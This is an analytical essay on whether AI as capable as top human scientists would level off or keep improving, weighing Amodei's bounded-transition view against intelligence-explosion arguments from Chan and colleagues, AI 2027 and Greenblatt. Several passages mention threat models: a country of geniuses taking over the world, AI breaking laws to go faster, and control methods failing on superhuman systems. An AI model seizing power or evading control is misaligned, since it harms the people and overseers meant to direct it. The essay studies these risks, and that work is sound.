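# Would AI systems as capable as the best human scientists stop near that level or keep improving?

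## What is a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and what could level off?

A "country of geniuses in a datacenter" is Dario Amodei's phrase for an AI system that would outdo the best human scientists at most intellectual work and run as millions of fast copies. Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, introduced the phrase in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay about how much good AI could do if everything goes right. The essay assumes such a system arrives and looks at the five to ten years after it. Amodei expects very large changes in that time, though not instant or unlimited ones. Many readers objected that millions of brilliant scientists could work on building better AI, and asked why AI would then stay anywhere near the level of the best humans.

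Amodei's formal term for the system is "powerful AI". (He dislikes "AGI", artificial general intelligence, the field's usual term for AI with roughly the range of a human mind.) He gives it six properties:

1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write difficult software from scratch.
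2. It has every interface that a person working remotely has: text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet. It can therefore order materials or direct people who are running an experiment.
3. It can take on a task that lasts hours, days or weeks and work through it alone, coming back with questions when it needs to, as a good employee would.
4. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and in theory it could design new ones for itself.
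5. The hardware that trained it can afterwards run millions of copies, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Slow equipment or slow software may hold the copies back.
6. The copies can work on separate tasks or together on one, perhaps with some groups trained further for particular jobs.

Millions of copies of a model could start running more or less at once when its training ends. Training a large model uses an enormous number of chips for months. Those chips are then free to run the finished model, and each copy needs only a small fraction of them.

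Amodei based his "millions" on the size of the computing clusters he expected by about 2027. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) similarly estimates that one leading AI company's present computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. The calculation assumes AI that matches human experts at AI research and costs about as much to run as today's systems. If the first such systems need far more computing for each answer, fewer could run at first.

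In June 2026, Amodei wrote that powerful AI would likely arrive if the scaling laws, the regular gains in ability that come with more computing power, held for another year or two.

### A minimum with no maximum

"Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" is a lower bound. A system slightly better than the best living chemist would meet it, and so would one that surpassed that chemist by as much as the chemist surpasses a child. Amodei repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), where he asked readers to imagine 50 million people "much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman, or technologist" but didn't specify how much more.

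His numbers are also too loose to support precise conclusions. In one sentence of the 2026 essay, he describes AI as running hundreds of times faster than humans and then as taking ten actions for every human one. The 50 million figure is part of a thought experiment, although the headline on a *Fortune* report by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *'Country of geniuses in a data center'*, presented it as a forecast for every AI cluster.

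Readers have filled the gap differently. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, treats "powerful AI" as another name for superintelligence. A commenter discussing *Machines of Loving Grace* on the forum LessWrong thought Amodei was assuming AI only two or three times smarter than the smartest human. Both readings fit the six properties.

The phrase "most relevant fields" also allows for a system that is weaker than the best humans in some fields. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from Google DeepMind, points out that AI systems' abilities may be uneven compared with human abilities. A system could surpass the best mathematicians years before it matches the best experimental biologists. It is therefore easier to define "genius level" separately for each field, as the ability of the best human scientists in that field.

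### More copies, faster copies, smarter copies

A country of geniuses can grow in the number of AI copies, their speed or the ability of each copy. Number and speed are close substitutes, because an efficiency gain that lets a copy run on half the hardware frees the other half to run a second copy or speed up the first. A capability gain lets each copy do things that earlier copies could not do at all.

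Take a million copies that work at ten times human speed. In one calendar year each copy gets through ten years of a human researcher's work, so the population supplies

1,000,000 × 10 = 10 million researcher-years per year.

Doubling either the number of copies or their speed brings the total to 20 million, without making any copy smarter. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a similar unit, "human researcher equivalents", to add up AI's contribution to research.

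Efficiency gains alone could greatly increase such totals. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, a figure they call conservative. If that continued, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten. After ten years, a fixed budget would buy about a million times as many copies, each with exactly the ability of the original. Ten years is a long time to extend any trend, and more advanced systems may need more computing, but the estimate doesn't depend on a breakthrough in what AI can do.

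Ten million researcher-years of AI work may not equal the work of ten million human scientists, partly because faster thinking doesn't shorten the wait for experiments. Suppose a biology project takes a year, half of it spent thinking and half waiting for cells to grow. At ten times human speed, the thinking takes about eighteen days instead of six months, but the cells still take six months to grow. The project now takes a little over six and a half months, so a tenfold gain in thinking speed less than doubles the rate of work. A hundredfold gain would save only about two more weeks.

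Adding more AI researchers also has limits. Chan and colleagues note that additional researchers may duplicate one another's efforts, and that some of the most valuable research is hard to divide into parts that can be done at the same time. Copies of a single model could be especially prone to duplication, since they start with the same knowledge and probably the same blind spots. Training groups of them differently, as Amodei suggests, might help. The copies would also have to share the available laboratories and computing power for experiments, and ten million researchers with the equipment of one million would often have to wait to use it.

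The comparison can also understate what the AIs could do. Genewein and colleagues list several advantages of digital minds, including that their owners can copy them without loss, memories included, and that what one copy learns can pass to the rest in bulk. Speed can also help where adding researchers would not. If a problem needs ten unbroken years of one person's thought, ten people will not solve it in a year, but one copy running at ten times human speed might. Researcher-years measure labour, so the AIs could make fewer or more discoveries than the figure suggests.

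Making each copy smarter may solve problems that adding more copies or running them faster cannot. Suppose a theorem's proof depends on an idea that no mathematician as good as today's best would ever have. A billion AI copies at that level would not find it either, however fast they ran. How many important problems are like this is an open question. If most can be solved by enough geniuses working for long enough, it matters less whether AI passes genius level.

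### Three things that could level off

People who say that AI will "level off" may mean any of three things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

People who say AI will level off may mean an ability plateau, in which individual systems stop becoming more capable. For example, every new model from 2030 on might match the best living chemist at chemistry and the best living mathematician at mathematics, but never surpass them. Cheaper chips could still increase the number of copies from ten million to a billion. Companies and laboratories would get more done each year, and the world might change a great deal, but no single system could do anything that the systems of 2030 could not.

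"Level off" may also refer to the pace of improvement. If each year's model is better than the last by the same amount, the pace is flat, but after twenty years AI would be far beyond the best humans. A falling pace may or may not lead to a ceiling. If the yearly steps are 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the total never gets past 2, so ability has a ceiling. If they are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, they also shrink towards zero, but the total eventually passes any number. So evidence that progress is slowing would not by itself show that there is a ceiling, let alone one at genius level.

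The last possibility is that AI's effect on the world levels off while its ability keeps improving. For example, AI might be able to design a promising drug in an afternoon by 2040, but doctors would still have to give the drug to patients and watch them for three years to see whether it works. The number of new medicines each year might then rise tenfold and stay there, even as AI kept improving. Chan and colleagues, who take the prospect of runaway AI progress very seriously, allow for something similar. They say that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

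The LessWrong discussion shows how easily the meanings get mixed up. One commenter complained that Amodei gave no argument that AI progress would stop at the level of top humans. Another replied that Amodei doesn't claim it would, and quoted a footnote in which he expects AI to "continue to get smarter quickly" and probably to help build still more powerful AI. He expects the benefits to level off because of "decreasing marginal returns to intelligence". The marginal return to intelligence is how much more gets done when the minds on a task become smarter and everything else stays the same. The second commenter disagreed with the footnote about the effects of greater intelligence. Evidence about whether AI systems keep improving will not settle that disagreement.

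In February 2026, Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel in *We are near the end of the exponential* that what surprised him most was how few people recognised how close that end was. He seems to have meant that models were nearly at the country of geniuses, since he had just described them progressing from the level of a good high-school student to that of a PhD. On that reading, he was predicting when AI would reach the minimum in his definition, without saying what would happen afterwards. Out of context, the phrase could be mistaken for a forecast that ability will soon flatten out.

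### Self-improvement, explosion and superintelligence

Recursive self-improvement is AI doing part or all of the work of building better AI, which then does more of that work. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), includes both an AI that improves its own files and an AI that builds an entirely new system. Recursive self-improvement in this broad sense has probably begun, since Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code and speeding up work on the next models. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces an older, stricter usage to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a change must make the system better at improving itself, not just better at its tasks.

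An intelligence explosion happens if the loop is strong enough that progress keeps accelerating for a time. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the term in 1965. Chan and colleagues use it for a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. A glossary in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes AI building better AI, faster each time, "resulting in exponential growth in AI capabilities". "Exponential" is arguably too weak a word, because in an explosion the growth rate itself goes up. A quantity that grows tenfold every year is already growing exponentially, and Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, now grows about that fast.

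An explosion in AI capabilities could not continue forever. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions and physical limits to bend the growth curve into an S shape, steep in the middle and flat at the top, but they say nobody yet knows where the bend would come for AI research. An explosion could therefore be followed by a plateau. The dispute over whether AI would stop near genius level is largely about how high that plateau would be.

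Superintelligence is AI far beyond the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Genewein and colleagues require it to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. They allow a collective of millions of copies to count as one system, so a large enough country of geniuses might meet this standard even if no member is better than the best humans. The question of whether ability stops near genius level is about the individual members, so here "superintelligence" has to mean an individual system far beyond any human.

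Amodei thinks AI will keep improving past genius level, but that experiments, institutions and other things that intelligence cannot speed up will limit its effect. Others expect AI to move quickly beyond genius level. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his series *Situational Awareness*, that huge numbers of automated AI researchers would soon produce vastly superhuman successors. Sceptics doubt the premise both sides share, that genius-level AI is coming soon or at all.

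## Why does Amodei expect a fast but bounded transition?

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei starts from two predictions that he thinks are wrong. Some people expect a "Singularity", in which superior intelligence builds on itself and solves nearly every scientific and engineering problem within days or even seconds. Amodei objects that someone would still have to build hardware and run experiments, which takes time however clever the planners are. Other people expect AI smarter than humans to add very little, because new technology already has to wait for data and for society to accept it. He finds this just as implausible. He can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very smart people would solve much faster, especially if they could direct other people's work as well as analyse data. (He notes that the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matthew Yglesias have raised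 this worry seriously, though he doubts that either fully believes it.)

Amodei expects the truth to be somewhere in between and to vary by task, so he needs a way to tell which tasks a country of geniuses would speed up, and by how much.

### What limits a country of geniuses

Amodei borrows the concept of marginal returns from economics. An air force, for example, needs both planes and pilots, and once every plane has a pilot, hiring more pilots achieves little. He suggests thinking about intelligence in the same way, by looking for whatever runs short when intelligence is plentiful. Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, opens a conference paper on AI by quoting the passage.

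Amodei lists five things that could run short or get in the way:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, so experiments on them take a certain time. Scientists often need many experiments in sequence, because they can't design the next one until they have seen the last one's results.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few accelerator measurements to choose between them. A superintelligent physicist might not do much better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
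- Some systems are too chaotic to predict. When three stars or planets orbit one another, tiny errors in measuring their positions grow exponentially. If an error grows tenfold each year, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only three years.
- Humans impose constraints. The law requires clinical trials for new drugs, for example, and an AI that respects the law can't skip them.
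- The laws of physics set some absolute limits. Nothing can travel faster than light, no matter who designs the engine.

Amodei separates limits that intelligence can't change in the short run from those it can't change at all. AI scientists might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now takes experiments on live animals, help build a bigger particle accelerator, or work out how to make clinical trials cheaper. He therefore expects these limits to slow progress heavily at first, and AI to get around more and more of them over time, though never all of them.

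The limits most likely to matter in the first ten years are slow experiments, poor data and cumbersome regulation, and these are largely the ones that Amodei expects intelligence to weaken. The speed of light will never change, but it isn't what is delaying a cure for cancer. Amodei's list of limits is therefore a good reason to doubt an instant transformation, but a much weaker reason to think that AI's effect would stay bounded for decades.

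### Fifty to a hundred years of biology in five to ten

Amodei applies the method most fully to biology, where he worked as a researcher. He guesses that powerful AI could make at least ten times as many major discoveries per year, which would fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He calls this the "compressed 21st century".

Amodei thinks that more than half of all progress in biology comes from perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things. One example is CRISPR, a technique for editing genes. If ingenuity is what limits such discoveries, a large number of AI geniuses could make many more of them.

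Amodei gives several reasons for thinking that ingenuity is what limits these discoveries. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could have come much earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it for general gene editing. Successful projects were often small and poorly funded, so money doesn't seem to have been decisive. And many discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue them at the same time.

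These arguments are reasonable, but the missing ideas may look easier to find in hindsight than they were. A biologist in 1990 would have had to pick the odd bacterial sequences behind CRISPR from thousands of other oddities, most of which led nowhere. Some scientists may also succeed repeatedly partly because success attracts better students and equipment. Amodei's tenfold figure is an informed guess, as he acknowledges.

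Amodei doesn't think clinical trials rule out the forecast, even though they can take many years. He argues that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. If a cancer drug extends life by a few months, it takes a huge study to tell the benefit from chance. Strong effects show up much faster, and regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. If AI-designed drugs worked well enough to take about a year from start to finish, there would be time for several attempts within a decade.

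Amodei is "very skeptical" that AI could produce 100 years of progress in one year, because animal experiments and new laboratory equipment would all have to work almost the first time. But he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. This seems odd at first, because it averages at least 100 years of progress per year.

Some steps have to happen one after another. Suppose a major discovery takes at least two years to get from the first idea to a working technique. Nobody would finish one in the first year, however many geniuses were at work. Ten years would leave room for five rounds of discovery, each building on the last and each with possibly hundreds of discoveries. Amodei's objection to 100 years of progress in one is therefore about delay, and he sets no firm limit on how much AI could do once the delays have passed.

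The transition Amodei expects is "bounded" in the sense that it is slower than a Singularity, but most people would still find the change astonishing. He expects the compressed century to eliminate most cancer and perhaps double the human lifespan to about 150 years.

### What waiting does to the total speed-up

A simple formula shows why faster thinking stops helping. Amodei doesn't use one, but computer scientists know it as Amdahl's law. Let *s* be the share of a project that consists of unavoidable waiting, and suppose that AI makes everything else *k* times faster. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

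1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*).

If a project would take human scientists ten years, including one year of waiting for cells to grow, then *s* is 0.1. If AI does the other nine years of work ten times faster, that work takes 0.9 years and the whole project takes 1.9 years, which is about 5.3 times faster. The table gives the total speed-up for larger values of *k*, and for a project with half as much waiting.

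| Speed-up of everything except waiting (*k*) | Total speed-up if 10% is waiting | Total speed-up if 5% is waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 16.8 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 19.6 |

If 10% of a ten-year project is spent waiting, making the thinking 1,000 times faster instead of 100 times faster saves only about a month. Even infinitely fast thinking couldn't make the project more than ten times faster, because the year of waiting would remain. The strength of Amodei's argument is that AI could improve enormously and barely shorten a project like this one.

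His forecast for biology fits these numbers quite well. If a tenth of the work is waiting and AI does the rest almost instantly, the work goes roughly ten times faster. To get 100 years of progress in one, waiting could take up no more than 1% of the original time, and few biologists would say that is true of their work.

But this ceiling holds only if *s* stays fixed. When AI is already 1,000 times faster at everything else, making it a million times faster raises the overall speedup from 9.9 to just under 10. Halving the waiting, for example by finding a way to skip every other experiment, raises it to 19.6. Amodei expects some progress here, and says in a footnote that AI may choose better experiments and learn more from each.

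Suppose 10% of a scientist's time is spent waiting for experiments. Making her thinking ten times faster would speed up her work about 5.3 times. If waiting stayed the same, further gains in thinking could never raise the total speed-up above ten. But if each further tenfold gain also halved the waiting, the total would rise to about 17 and then 39. Running the same scientist faster wouldn't shorten her experiments. A smarter scientist might reduce the waiting by thinking of an experiment that nobody else would, in which case it would matter whether AI passes genius level.

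The formula also describes a single project. With enough laboratories, a country of geniuses could run thousands of projects at once, and so could make many more discoveries each year even if each project took just as long.

### Can intelligence get around institutions?

Some writers outside the AI industry think *s* is larger than Amodei allows. In *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, Tyler Cowen agrees with much of the essay but expects slower progress, because he considers human imperfections and existing institutions and laws "more binding" than Amodei does. The post is only a few lines long and doesn't estimate how much slower progress would be.

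The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues the point at more length in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*. He thinks economic growth depends on making physical things, which takes materials and a lot of trial and error, and on getting people to cooperate. In his view, a lack of intelligence isn't what holds growth back today. His example is a poor city that needs clean water. Engineers already know what a good municipal water system looks like, but residents don't want to pay more, water workers fear for their jobs, and shopkeepers don't want the streets dug up. In some cities, armed gangs make money by reselling water at very high prices. Fukuyama says an AI could understand all of this and still have no way of overcoming these obstacles.

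Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* makes a similar argument about American regulators. AI might design a different drug for each patient, but the usual clinical trial tests one drug on many people. Someone would have to change the rules, and people have been proposing reforms to American healthcare for decades without much success. More proposals from AI might not help if the problem is a lack of political will.

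These are informed judgements, and none of the three writers measures how much time institutions add. Fukuyama overreaches when he says that no amount of superintelligence could simulate how material objects behave. AlphaFold, his own example of what AI has achieved, predicts protein shapes that biologists would otherwise have to work out in the laboratory. The water example is more convincing, because better predictions wouldn't make people happier about higher bills.

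In the best reply, a LessWrong commenter doesn't see how anyone could be confident that most of these bottlenecks have no way around them, because the AIs could put many times more thought into a single problem than our whole civilisation has ever put into any problem. Another commenter suggests that humanlike robots could make experiments at least ten times faster than when AI relies on human hands. In the city's case, if AI designed a water purifier cheap enough for every household, residents could have clean water without the new pipes, and perhaps nobody would have to win the political fight.

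I don't think this reply defeats the argument, but it does weaken it.

Nobody knows in advance which delays can be worked around, and those that can't will determine how fast the work goes. If AI removed nine of a project's ten delays, the tenth would still limit the total speed-up, though the limit would be higher than if more delays remained.

Commenters on the LessWrong post *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence* have had much the same argument about experiments. One points out that physicists' best theory of the basic laws fits on a postcard, so in principle most experiments only save us calculation. Others reply that you can't learn what a dog is from the laws. An AI would have to learn such facts by looking, although it might need far fewer experiments than humans do. That seems right, and it suggests that *s* would shrink without reaching zero.

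### Footnote 10

In the tenth footnote of his essay, Amodei grants that AI will probably help build better AI, but he assumes that "its effect will be smaller than you might imagine" because of decreasing marginal returns to intelligence. The footnote addresses critics' frequent charge that he forgets AI would keep improving.

In footnote 10, "its effect" could mean the effect of self-improvement on AI's own ability or the effect of smarter AI on the world. The first reading would be close to predicting an ability plateau. Amodei's next sentence makes clear that he means the second, because he expects AI to keep getting smarter quickly while "non-intelligence factors" eventually limit what it achieves. In the formula, *k* keeps rising and *s* holds the total down. The footnote therefore predicts a bounded effect but no ability plateau.

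Amodei's footnote covers only scientific progress "outside AI", so it leaves open how fast AI research could go. AI researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow, although they do have to wait for computing power. Amodei also doesn't say when "eventually" is. His evidence from biology points against falling returns, at least up to genius level. If a handful of exceptional people make most of the great discoveries, a little more ability at the top seems to matter a lot. Returns may start to fall somewhere above the best humans, but the essay doesn't show where.

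Some readers have nonetheless taken Amodei to be predicting a plateau. The LessWrong commenters thought he expected AI to stop at or slightly above the level of the smartest humans, and *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence* cites conversations with Anthropic employees to support a similar reading. Several commenters objected that Amodei only expects less impact from superintelligence than the post's author does. The author replied that he was using "superintelligence" loosely, for a bundle of beliefs that includes very smart AI quickly getting past what look like fundamental bottlenecks. Much of the disagreement was therefore about the effects of superintelligence.

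Amodei's essay is easy to misread because he describes one country of geniuses and then forecasts what it could do over 5 to 10 years, without including the smarter systems he expects to arrive in the meantime.

The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted on the blog Noahpinion, comes close to predicting a plateau. He compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder, which hardly matters once the ball is nearly round. That would be a limit on intelligence itself, whereas the limits Amodei describes are in the world that intelligence acts on.

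Amodei's limit is also partly a matter of choice. In another footnote, he says that the pace he describes is probably close to the most that society could absorb "without extreme turbulence". He also assumes that a well-behaved AI would refuse to break laws or harm people to go faster. An AI willing to do either would face fewer limits.

### What Amodei has said since

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that AI self-improvement had already started, would "accelerate rapidly", and might be only one or two years from the point where one generation of AI builds the next on its own. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he strongly believed the country of geniuses would arrive within a year or two. Amodei himself was more careful, seeing "a decent chance" of powerful AI in that time and a very strong chance in the next few years.

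He also treated physical limits differently when he wrote about AI's dangers rather than its benefits. He thought that a country of geniuses would have a good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. Its lack of a body wouldn't necessarily stop it, because it could take control of existing robots or speed up the design of new ones. This is consistent with the 2024 essay, since an AI trying to seize power wouldn't wait for regulators, but it means that much of the essay's argument applied only to AI that people could trust.

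Amodei repeated that argument in an interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, which New Savanna's *Claude's constitution and other matters AI* (2026) dates to 12 February 2026. According to extracts in the comments on the LessWrong post, he doubted that a "Machine God" would be much more effective at problems in biology than 100 million geniuses. He said the ceiling on useful intelligence is extremely high in chess or Go, but the real world has many more limits. He allowed that "maybe you can go above the genius level", so again he was not predicting a plateau.

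Amodei was also clearer about the role of choice. He told Douthat that an AI that didn't have to care about humans could go to Mars, build automated factories and create its own society. But he said AI meant to improve human society can only do so up to a certain rate if we want the change to be humane.

In his interview with Patel that month, Amodei described no slowdown in AI's improvement. He said that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, was bringing the same kind of steady gains that earlier training methods had. According to notes on the conversation, he expected a country of geniuses in one to three years, gave a 90% chance of one within a decade, and thought the economy would take longer to put such AI to use. The delay matters to his own company because buying computing power even a year too early could bankrupt it, even if it was right about where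 AI was heading.

Amodei has since strengthened the first half of footnote 10. In 2024 he thought AI would probably help build better AI, and by 2026 he was saying it had begun to. He still held the second half almost unchanged in February 2026, as a claim about how quickly AI can benefit a society whose rules it respects. It is much less reassuring about the dangers he described in January, because the limits may hold back benefits more than harms. For example, a new drug must pass clinical trials before it can help anyone, but a cyberattack doesn't need a regulator's approval.

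## Why do critics expect AI to pass genius level soon after reaching it?

Amodei's critics object that he describes a country of geniuses whose abilities then stay at about the same level for years. Zvi wrote that the January 2026 essay covers only modest gains in ability, up to genius level, and that Amodei "implicitly claims advancements mostly stop" there. Zvi was agreeing with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who makes the point more mildly. Greenblatt accepts that Amodei expects fast progress, at least until AI surpasses humans, but objects that Amodei never considers what happens if AI then quickly becomes vastly more capable than any human.

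Greenblatt thinks AI could pass genius level soon after reaching it because AIs would take over AI research. They might then make many years of software progress, possibly decades, in one calendar year. The AI at the end of that year might work on quite different principles, so experience with today's models would be of little use in predicting its behavior. He also doubts that today's methods for controlling AI would work on systems so far beyond human ability. That is a large part of why he puts the chance of AI taking power from humans at about 40%.

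Greenblatt and Zvi expect genius-level AI to arrive later than Amodei does, but they expect AI to pass that level much sooner after reaching it. In January 2026, Greenblatt gave "powerful AI" about a 25% chance of arriving within three years and a 50% chance within eight. Zvi thought it unlikely by the end of 2027.

### The argument in five premises

The case for AI passing genius level rests on five premises:

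1. AI research is one of the fields that the geniuses master.
2. A company can put very large numbers of them to work on it.
3. More and better research labour makes AI improve faster.
4. No ceiling on ability lies near the level of the best human scientists.
5. Nobody stops the process.

Amodei accepts most of this and disagrees with his critics mainly about how much the smarter systems could achieve. But a forecast for the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives should include those systems, and the critics are right that he says very little about them in his essays.

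The premises also don't establish how soon any of this would happen. Suppose superintelligence is fifty years away at today's pace. If millions of AI researchers only doubled the pace, it would still be twenty-five years away. Whether it arrives soon depends on how much extra labour speeds up AI progress.

AI research may be one of the first fields that AI masters. Chan and colleagues point out that the work is mostly digital and often has clear measures of success. AI companies also know their own work better than anyone else's, and automating it would give them a large advantage over rivals. The feedback loop could therefore start before a full country of geniuses exists.

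Chan and colleagues estimate an AI workforce in the millions by counting tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate roughly 10 trillion tokens a day. In one test of AI research skills, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or one human working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers, and allowing for a tenfold error either way gives 2 million to 200 million.

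This calculation counts all the computing power OpenAI has for running models, which would leave none for its customers. But even a tenth of the central estimate would be 2 million researchers.

Chan and colleagues argue that research labour matters because progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many AI researchers, or if they worked a tenth as fast. That seems right, but it doesn't follow that ten times as many researchers would speed progress up dramatically. In Amodei's air force example, losing nine out of ten pilots would ground most of the planes, but hiring ten times as many wouldn't put any more planes in the air. The effect of adding researchers depends on whether AI research is already short of something else, such as computing power.

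### From Good to AI 2027

I. J. Good made the original argument in his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so this machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still.

Good's argument starts with a machine far more capable than the best humans, so it doesn't explain how AI would get from genius level to well beyond it. An AI that only equals the best human researchers can't have ideas beyond theirs, but millions of fast-thinking copies can reach the same ideas much sooner. Leopold Aschenbrenner made this version of the argument in 2024, predicting that automated researchers could make about a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less.

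*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes the process month by month. A fictional company, OpenBrain, first builds a "superhuman coder", which AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* defines as an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. Next comes a superhuman AI researcher, which can do the best human AI researcher's job, also much faster and more cheaply. It is followed by a superintelligent AI researcher, which is vastly better at AI research than any human, and then by artificial superintelligence, which is much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

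AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* gives each milestone a multiplier for how many times faster AI research goes with the AI's help than with humans alone. It also estimates how long human researchers would take to get from one milestone to the next by improving only the software.

| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Research multiplier | Human time to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25 | 19 years |
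| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | December 2027 | 2,000 | – |

The superhuman AI researcher is roughly at genius level in AI research, so the scenario allows only four months from there to superintelligence.

Those four months depend on the multiplier rising along the way. At a steady 25 times human speed, 19 years of research would take about nine months. But the AIs improve as they work, and by the next milestone they work at 250 times human speed. If the multiplier rises smoothly with each year's worth of progress, the 19 years take about three and a half months, compared with three in the scenario. The next 95 years would take about two months on the same assumption, compared with one in the scenario.

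The estimates of how long humans would need are the weakest part of the calculation, because nobody has done the research. The 80% interval for the 19-year estimate runs from 2.3 to 380 years. With the same rising multiplier, 380 years of human research would take the AIs about six years instead of a few months. For the 95-year estimate, the interval runs from 2.4 to a million years. A million years of human research would take the AIs well over a thousand years. The forecast date for superintelligence therefore ranges from June 2027 to after 2100, so even under these estimates, AI could stay below superintelligence for a very long time.

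The group behind the scenario has since changed its dates. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model had, mainly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. An August 2026 revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved the dates slightly earlier and reported somewhat more confidence in them.

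So the 2027 dates in the table no longer represent the group's forecast. The group mainly changed its estimate of AI's usefulness before it reaches genius level, so the later start doesn't by itself mean a slower climb from there to superintelligence. But the revision is a reason to be careful with the larger multipliers, such as 250, which nobody can yet observe. The group had to lower its estimate of the early speed-ups even though researchers can observe how much AI speeds up their work today.

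Other evidence, however, has led forecasters to expect faster progress. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) predicts that AI will improve noticeably faster in 2026 than in 2025, partly because AI has become more useful for AI research.

### How the feedback loop would work

Chan and colleagues give the most careful account of the mechanism. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers, as well as people who work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They focus on software because a company can use a better model for research almost immediately. Better hardware usually takes years because companies have to make the chips and build the data centers.

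Better AI gives a company a larger, faster and more skilled research workforce, which then produces still better AI. Older technologies have had similar loops. Better computer chips, for example, run better tools for designing chips, but human engineers still do much of the work. As AI takes over more of the research, each improvement speeds up a larger share of it. Once AI does all the research, even today's rate of efficiency gains would multiply the workforce a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seventy years to grow that much.

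Chan and colleagues name four things that could slow the loop down. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Experiments need computing power, and training needs data. Some research tasks may be hard to automate. And some steps, such as training a large model, take time no matter who does them.

The paper has the most evidence about ideas getting harder to find, for which it uses a number called *r*, the returns to research effort. Roughly, when research labour doubles, software quality eventually doubles *r* times. If AI does all the research, each doubling in software quality also doubles the research labour. Progress therefore accelerates if *r* is above 1, because each round of the loop yields more than the one before, and fades if *r* is below 1, because each round yields less.

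Past progress in three areas of AI research suggests that *r* is between 1.2 and 1.9. To see what this would mean, Chan and colleagues start from an estimate that software improvements now double the efficiency of training every 4.5 months. With their average figures, each further doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. Nine doublings then take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then AI would be improving more than ten times as fast as it does today, so a year of progress at today's rate would take about five weeks.

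The estimates of *r* are very uncertain. In two of the three areas, the 90% interval includes values below 1, at which the loop would fade. The data also come from years when companies were rapidly buying more chips, so some of the progress credited to research may have come from the chips. If so, the true *r* is lower than estimated. It could also be higher, because most estimates leave out improvements that companies make to a model after its main training.

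This calculation also doesn't establish that AI would pass genius level, because "software quality" can rise either when each copy becomes smarter or when each copy needs less computing power to run. Nine doublings multiply software quality by 512. If all of that gain came from efficiency, a company would have 512 times as many geniuses, but none of them would be smarter than before.

The estimates of *r* measure how efficiently companies can train models. An explosion is unlikely to consist entirely of efficiency gains, because a company that can train a model on fewer chips can also train a more capable one on all of its chips. But the calculation counts a more capable researcher as a larger number of ordinary ones, which Chan and colleagues call "potentially questionable". They add that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius, so gains in ability might count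 for more than they assume. Whether such gains continue past the best humans still depends on there being no ceiling near genius level, which the equations can't establish.

Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, sometimes mixed and in places indirect, and they don't put a probability on an intelligence explosion. They see a "coherent pathway" to one that fits what we know. They think the productivity gains from AI in AI research are still too small to set one off but are probably getting close. They are more confident that governments should prepare, because the stakes are high and there may be little time to act once an explosion starts.

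### Which of Amodei's limits apply to AI research?

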